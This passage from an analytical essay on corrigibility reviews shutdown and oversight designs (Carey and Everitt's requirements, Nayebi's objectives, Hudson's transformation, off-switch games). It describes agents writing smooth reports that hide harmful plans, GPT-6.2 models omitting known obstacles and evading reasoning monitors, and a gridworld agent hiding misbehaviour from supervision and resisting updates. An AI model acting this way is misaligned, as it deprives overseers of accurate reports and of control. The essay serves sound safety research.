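This approach can fail when the expensive weapon is a mace, because the match both changes the player's ranking and teaches them to fight with a mace. The designers have restored the ranking but not the skill. The two always change together in the game's data, so the matchmaking system can't determine which one leads to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to skill, it keeps matching new players against opponents with maces even though the ranking is restored.

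The server agent could make the same mistake. Suppose a ticketing system opens a ticket for every problem a report lists. After a candid report, the operators have low confidence, the system opens eight tickets, and the agent earns 6 points that week. After a smooth report, they have high confidence, the system opens two tickets, and the agent earns 10 points. If designers tell the agent to plan as if confidence were always low, it has to predict what would happen in a week with a smooth report, two tickets and low confidence, a combination that has never occurred.

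| What the agent's model treats as the cause | Candid report | Smooth report, with confidence held low | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' confidence | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Number of tickets | 6 | 10 | Smooth |

Both models fit every week on record, and the operators get a smooth report whether confidence or tickets are the real cause. If confidence is the cause, perhaps because worried operators give the agent less work, the second model makes the agent act exactly as if it were trying to win their confidence. If tickets are the cause, the smooth report does save work, as in the opening example.

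More data may not help much. Armstrong and Gorman point out that the few records that separate the two causes will come from unusual people. One player might ignore the weapons' power but buy the mace because it looks good, and the game might then base its treatment of every player on that player's behavior. For the server agent, the equivalent could be a single operator who distrusts all reports, whatever they contain.

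In a reply to the post, Carey and colleagues agreed that an agent can still influence something it has no control incentive on, and they changed their term to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was worse than an ordinary side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected variable. He seems right, because a side effect of saving effort ends when candor becomes easier, while an agent that uses tickets as a stand-in for confidence will keep looking for ways to raise confidence.

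Another commenter, who had developed the related method of counterfactual planning, thought the method still had value. In his example, a website suggests five posts in turn, and the reader leaves at the first one they don't click. They have a 50% chance of clicking each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking the first panda post, but it makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later one. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97. If the website plans as if the reader's tastes won't change, it calculates an average of only about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it suggests cats.

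The same commenter noted that this gives no protection if every available post changes people's opinions. He also showed how to extend the method to the mace by restoring the player's skill as well as their ranking. Designers could treat the server agent's tickets the same way, then its workload, then anything else that changes with confidence. But each addition makes the agent's plans less realistic. He observed that if the aim is to keep weakening the game's ability to maximize purchases, picking opponents at random would be simpler.

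### Missing obstacles in GPT-6.2's reports

Current AI systems also leave things out of their reports, and it can be hard to tell why. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A person reading a report with such an omission could easily conclude the work was complete.

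OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes the obstacles as "known" in a summary quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so the models weren't simply unaware of them. But a model can leave out something it knows without gaining anything from the reader's mistake. A higher rate of omission therefore doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone, although the title of the card's section "Blocker Deception" suggests a purpose.

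At least two explanations for the omissions are plausible, and neither is established. Training may have rewarded reports that made the work look finished, in which case the models were rewarded for influencing the raters. Or the omissions may be a side effect of brevity. OpenAI advertises that both models need fewer output tokens (units of text) and that Astra's writing has less filler. A model that learned to write less may have left out some obstacles along with the filler, much as the server agent leaves out the awkward details.

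OpenAI also found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models can evidently report obstacles when told to, which fits the second explanation slightly better. It doesn't rule out the first, because a model that had learned to please its raters would probably follow such an instruction too.

Reading the models' reasoning might reveal a motive, but this is becoming less reliable. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

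Researchers could test for intent more directly by giving a model the same blocked task under two conditions. They would tell it in one that the reader of its report will decide whether to let it continue, and in the other that this decision is already final. If the model omits obstacles from its report more often when the decision is still open, it is probably trying to influence the reader. If it omits them equally often in both conditions, but less often when it has room for a longer report, brevity is more likely the cause.

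## What must be added so that operators decide on good information?

An agent with no motive to influence its operators may still send them a report that glosses over problems, because it takes less effort to write. Designers therefore have to set requirements for the outcome as well as remove motives. Carey and Everitt state three.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In the formulas below, W measures how well things go by the operators' true values, with 0 as an acceptable level. W_stop is what W would be if the agent shut down, and "info" is everything the operators observe before they decide.

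```
Obedience:  P(agent shuts down | do(request = stop)) = 1
Vigilance:  if E[W | info] < E[W_stop | info], then request = stop
Caution:    E[W_stop] ≥ 0
```

Obedience covers the step from the request to the shutdown, including the shutdown of any helper programs, and vigilance covers the operators' decision. Vigilance's averages use the agent's real policy, so they depend on what a report actually implies, not on what the operators think it implies. When the server agent's smooth reports hid half of its harmful plans, a plan with a clean report was worth about −0.67. Operators who let such a plan continue aren't vigilant, even if the choice seems sensible to them. Stopping every plan counts as vigilant even if the operators read nothing.

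Caution is needed because an obedient agent can still harm vigilant operators. Suppose the server agent has rebuilt the company's systems so that nothing else can run them. The operators lose 5 points if they let it continue and 8 if they stop it. Vigilance doesn't require them to stop it, since that would be worse, and the agent would obey if they did, but they still lose 5 points. Caution rules this agent out because stopping it does harm.

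Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets all three requirements, and prove that such an agent is beneficial, meaning that the average of W is at least 0. The proof compares continuing with stopping for each thing the operators might observe:

1. If stopping is better on that information, vigilant operators ask the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. W then equals W_stop.
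2. Otherwise, W is on average at least as high as W_stop.
3. So W is on average at least as high as W_stop overall, and caution makes the average of W_stop at least 0.

The result doesn't guarantee that operators decide on good information, because nothing in the definition requires the agent to provide it. With candid reports, the server agent's operators averaged 1 point. If the reports are so poor that the operators stop every plan, they get 0, and the agent still meets all three requirements. Carey and Everitt note that better information lets operators stay vigilant with fewer shutdowns.

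The definition also allows selective reporting. Suppose the agent hides the danger in a quarter of its harmful plans. The operators still average 0.25 points by trusting clean reports, so trusting them is the right choice given what the operators know, and they count as vigilant. Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. That seems too strong, because vigilance depends on comparing average outcomes, and an agent can hide some bad plans among enough good ones.

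They acknowledge that the agent could still manipulate people in other ways if it makes up for the manipulation. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. An agent could even manipulate people into being vigilant.

### Why the requirements are so strict

Obedience and vigilance must both hold with probability 1. Carey and Everitt justify this with a test called non-obstruction, which an agent passes if people would still do at least as well as under a shutdown if their values changed. They prove that an agent passes for every change that leaves the operators vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Any exception fails the test, because someone could have values that make that exception extremely harmful. If an agent lapses in one week out of 1,000 and each lapse loses 5 points, the average loss is only 0.005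 points a week, but if each lapse loses a million points, the average is 1,000 points a week.

The test also distinguishes instructable agents from agents that only shut down at the right times. In the chatbot example, one policy manipulates the user, works out what they really want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. This policy shuts down whenever it should, but if the user's values changed so that they only wanted the chatbot to obey, it would be worth −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. Operators who might change their minds therefore need an agent that does more than guess their wishes correctly.

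### What the indifference methods have to assume

Carey and Everitt list the conditions under which utility indifference and causal indifference meet these requirements. Both set the shutdown utility to −k if the agent keeps running after an order to stop and to 0 if it shuts down.

| Assumption | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| The operators stay vigilant | After any first action that is best for normal work given "continue" | Under every optimal plan, once k is large enough |
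| The agent can still obey | After any such first action | Under at least one plan |
| Stopping does no harm | Under every plan | Under every optimal plan, once k is large enough |
| Both orders have some chance of occurring | Required | Not required |
| What follows | The agent obeys orders that actually arise | The agent obeys even an order set from outside |

A large enough k makes a causally indifferent agent obey shutdown orders. Suppose normal work is worth at most 10 points, and the agent is considering a plan that would ignore 1% of forced shutdown orders. By the formula in the proof, any k above 2,000 makes the agent reject that plan.

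No value of k can ensure that the operators are vigilant, because k penalizes the agent only for running after a shutdown order. In the server example, a smooth report adds 0.1 to normal utility and doesn't affect whether the agent obeys, so the agent prefers it whether k is 10 or 10 million. If the operators trust the report, the first assumption is false and the theorem doesn't apply.

Carey and Everitt call this a bridging assumption. It takes for granted what the method was supposed to provide, but the theorem is still useful as a checklist. Designers who rely on indifference have to show by some other means that the agent's reports will leave its operators vigilant.

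### Making vigilance a constraint

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm writes the requirements directly into the agent's choice. For any task score R, the agent solves:

```
maximize    E[R]
subject to  P(operators are vigilant) = 1
            P(agent shuts down | do(request = stop)) = 1
            E[W_stop] ≥ 0
```

If any policy satisfies the constraints, the algorithm returns one that is shutdown instructable. When the operators trust clean reports, it chooses the candid report, which earns 1.0, over the smooth one, which earns 1.1 but misleads them.

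But an optimizer tends to go as far as its constraints allow. Suppose the agent can choose what share of its harmful plans to disguise, and each disguise saves a little effort. The operators remain vigilant until that share exceeds one third, so the agent disguises exactly one third. The operators' average falls from 1 point to 0, the minimum the theorem guarantees.

Carey and Everitt raise a deeper objection themselves. Vigilance and caution both refer to W, so the algorithm needs the operators' true values as an input. If designers could supply those values, they could tell the agent to maximize them and would have much less need for a way to instruct it. A corrigible agent is also supposed to protect people from mistakes in specifying those values.

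If the server agent's designers made such a mistake, believing that a harmful plan loses 6 points when it really loses 20, they would let the agent disguise up to a third of harmful plans. The limit should be a tenth, and operators who trust clean reports would average about −2.3 points.

They reply that several existing methods are meant to produce something close to vigilance without a full account of anyone's values. AI advisors could debate the merits of a plan in front of the operators. Developers could train an agent to explain the consequences of its plans, use indifference methods to remove a motive to lie, and detect lies with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. For caution, they point to penalties that favor small or reversible effects.

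These methods would help the server agent's operators to different degrees. A debate adds little if both advisors read only the agent's report, but an advisor with access to the raw logs could point out what the report omits. A lie detector may fail to flag a report that seems free of problems only because it is short.

Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short of certainty, and don't specify how close they must come. For an obedient and cautious agent, their proof implies a rough limit on how much lapses by operators weaken the guarantee. If operators lapse in 2% of weeks, and a lapse leads to an outcome at most 50 points worse than stopping would have, the guarantee falls by at most 1 point a week. Partial methods are therefore worth having, but designers still need to know the most harm a lapse could do.

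Obedience requires a definition of shutdown, though it doesn't depend on anyone's values. For example, suddenly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous.

### Ranking truthfulness above the task

Designers could instead make honesty part of the goal and rank it above the work. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five separate objectives, in order of priority:

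1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch as likely to work as it was before.
3. Make only true statements.
4. Have little effect on how well a chosen set of other goals could be met.
5. Do the task.

The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of all five, with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the others. Suppose the task scores between −10 and 10 with a weight of 1, low impact has a weight of 41, and truthfulness has a weight of 50. Truthfulness scores +1 if every statement is true and −1 otherwise, so a lie lowers the total by 100 points. A lie could gain at most 20 points on the task and 41 on impact, so the assistant never lies.

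Nayebi proves this by replacing each lie with a true statement or silence and showing that the score rises. Silence therefore counts as fully truthful. Nayebi concedes in the proof that a truthful message can leave out crucial information.

The last step of the proof gives the assistant a reason to choose what to leave out. Among the messages that the higher objectives still allow, it picks the one that maximizes the average of:

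```
P(approve | message) · (value of acting) + P(refuse | message) · (value of stopping)
```

If these values match the operators' own, the best message leads them to approve good actions and refuse bad ones. But suppose the task score is 10 whenever the server agent runs and 0 when it stops. The message "The upgrade passed every test" gets approval 90% of the time, and adding that the upgrade switches off a security check lowers this to 50%. Both messages are true, so unless the fourth objective distinguishes between them, the agent sends the shorter one, which has an expected score of 9 instead of 5.

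In the 2026 workshop version of the paper, Nayebi responds that the fourth objective blocks true but misleading statements when they lead toward irreversible outcomes. It can block them if the designers' list of protected goals includes whatever the statements put at risk. The objective may give almost no weight to the approval of a poor upgrade that someone can later undo.

One protected goal Nayebi suggests is the chance that someone switches the agent off in the next step. The formula takes the highest chance across all the actions people might take, so it measures whether they could press the switch, not whether they will. The result stays the same if the agent talks them out of pressing it. Designers could use the actual chance of shutdown instead, but the agent would then lose points for an honest report that alarmed people.

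Nayebi also proves that the assistant benefits people on average, but the proof assumes vigilance and caution and then applies Carey and Everitt's theorem. The result fails without vigilance. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The assistant waits, tells the truth, gets approval and acts, so the outcome is worth −2.

The design is demanding because its builders need a reliable measure for each objective and a person to approve each action. The 2025 version suggests scoring truthfulness by checking statements against retrieved documents. It adds that current honesty tests work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, and that agents working for hours will need richer data. The later version says the results are not a ready-to-use solution for today's language models. Ranking truthfulness this high would remove false statements,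 which is a substantial benefit, but an agent could still shape beliefs by choosing which true statements to make.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation doesn't need a measure of truth and works with almost any goal. It scores each action as if the agent would refuse updates, then adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent doesn't look further ahead than this score, so later orders can't lower it.

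The bonus is the same however the operators reach their decision. With a bonus of 0.1, the smooth report scores 1.2 and the candid one 1.1, so the agent still writes the smooth one. The method leaves vigilance and caution to the original goal, so designers could add 0.2 points to that goal for a candid report. This would raise the candid report's score to 1.3, enough to change the agent's choice, but designers would first need a way to recognize candid reports.

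Hudson's paper discusses a different kind of manipulation, in which the critic, the component that predicts rewards, might steer the agent toward actions that are easy to predict. Hudson's remedy is to have two critics compete, so that neither gains by influencing the agent's choice. This does not protect the operators from manipulation.

Still, the method removes one important reason to keep operators uninformed. In one of Hudson's experiments, an agent in a small grid earned a point for every fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. If it picked an unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that would make it avoid unripe fruit.

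An ordinary agent that could refuse updates picked about eight unripe fruits per run under supervision and refused nearly every update. An agent that had to accept updates learned to hide its picking of unripe fruit, taking about five where nobody was watching and only 0.33 under supervision. The transformed agent picked unripe fruit in plain view and accepted an update about 98% of the time, on average after about two steps. An agent given a large reward for accepting updates did nearly as well, but it sometimes ignored ripe fruit to seek an update.

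This is useful evidence that forced obedience can teach an agent to avoid observation, and that Hudson's scoring can prevent this. It doesn't test reports, because the agent didn't report anything or have anyone to persuade. Hudson also warns that an agent may prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect of its actions, and a smooth report prevents shutdown in this way.

### A shared goal and different information

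An agent that wanted what its operators want might have no reason to mislead them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this case in their 2017 off-switch game, where an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The AI and the person get the same payoff, but only the person knows whether the action is good. If the action might be either good or bad, the AI does best to let a rational person decide.

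That result assumes the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files, and an AI has code that might do it. The person's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the code is of a legacy or modern type, with even odds in each case. Only the person knows the version, and only the AI knows the type. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

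| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks first. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the person agrees. The overall average is 1.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code then yields an average payoff of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. With modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which yields an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, the best any pair of strategies can achieve without messages. A helpful AI with a perfectly rational user therefore bypasses the user half the time.

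The AI could fix this with a single message telling the person which type of code it had. The person would then agree only in the two good cases, and the average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, with the AI always asking. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, some optimal arrangement has it always defer to the person. They also prove that if the person can communicate everything they have observed, some optimal arrangement has the AI never defer.

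Partial communication has less predictable effects. Adding possible messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message for the AI changes its behavior from always asking to almost never asking. Giving the person better information can also make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the AI runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

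A shared goal can even give the AI a reason to withhold information. Garber and colleagues consider a person who draws no conclusions from the AI's decision to ask. Giving this person better information can then lower the shared payoff, so the AI may prefer to give them less.

A simplified server example shows how withholding information can help both the agent and its operators. Suppose the agent may only ask for approval of a repair or switch itself off, and it asks only when it knows that the repair is sound. A sound repair is worth 5. A flawed one is worth −8 on a busy day and 0 on a quiet day. Half of all repairs are flawed, and half of all days are busy. Operators who forget that the agent asks only about sound repairs value a repair at (5 − 8)/2 = −1.5 on a busy day and refuse it. If they don't know what kind of day it is, they value it at 0.5 and approve it. Not telling them that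 the day is busy is therefore better for both them and the agent, because the repair is sound.

The withholding is harmless here only because the agent's goal is exactly right. If the agent wrongly believed a repair was sound, or valued it more than the operators did, the operators would lack the fact that might have made them refuse. Designers would therefore have to give the agent the operators' own goal, which is harder than anything Hudson's method requires. The model also assumes that human feedback is free, that there is only one round, and that the person is rational. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about.

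Carey and Everitt give a similar warning about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns a person's preferences while trying to satisfy them. The original game is based on this method. In their example, the AI can scramble a person's report of which of three options they want, then decode it. Leaving the person alone and following the report is worth 2/3. Scrambling the report is worth slightly more if the AI predicts the scrambling correctly, but −2/3 if it has the wrong model of the person.

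### What the added requirements cost

Thorstad thinks that whether the high "safety tax" in lost performance is justified depends on how much systems resist shutdown and why. He thinks the arguments that it would be difficult to shut down an agent that would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe need further assumptions and evidence. If he is right, a design that slows an agent down every day gives up a lot of performance to guard against a difficulty that has not been established.

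Some of these designs fit his description. Nayebi's assistant always asks, and in the file-deletion game without messages, always asking lowers the average payoff from 1.75 to 1, a loss of about 43%. Hudson also notes that philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal that an agent compare only histories of equal length can reduce performance.

Hudson's main theorem bears on Thorstad's claim, though it isn't a reply to him. It shows that a transformed agent can pursue its original goal as well as an untransformed one until the first update or shutdown order arrives, provided that outcomes depend on the agent's actions and not on its goal. The transformed agent may do better, because it puts no effort into preventing updates. In gridworld tests of shutdown, it reached its target in every run when no order could arrive. When orders could arrive, it accepted a shutdown in about 90% of runs, close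 to the maximum possible, while the other agents did so in fewer than 10%.

In theory, then, an agent can be obedient with little loss of performance, but Hudson's theorem doesn't cover the separate loss from giving operators good information. A candid report lowers the server agent's score from 1.1 to 1.0, a loss of about 9%. It also raises the operators' average from −0.5 to 1 if they would otherwise have trusted the smooth report, and from 0 to 1 if they would otherwise have stopped every plan. Measuring only the agent's performance would show the 9% loss but not the operators' gain.
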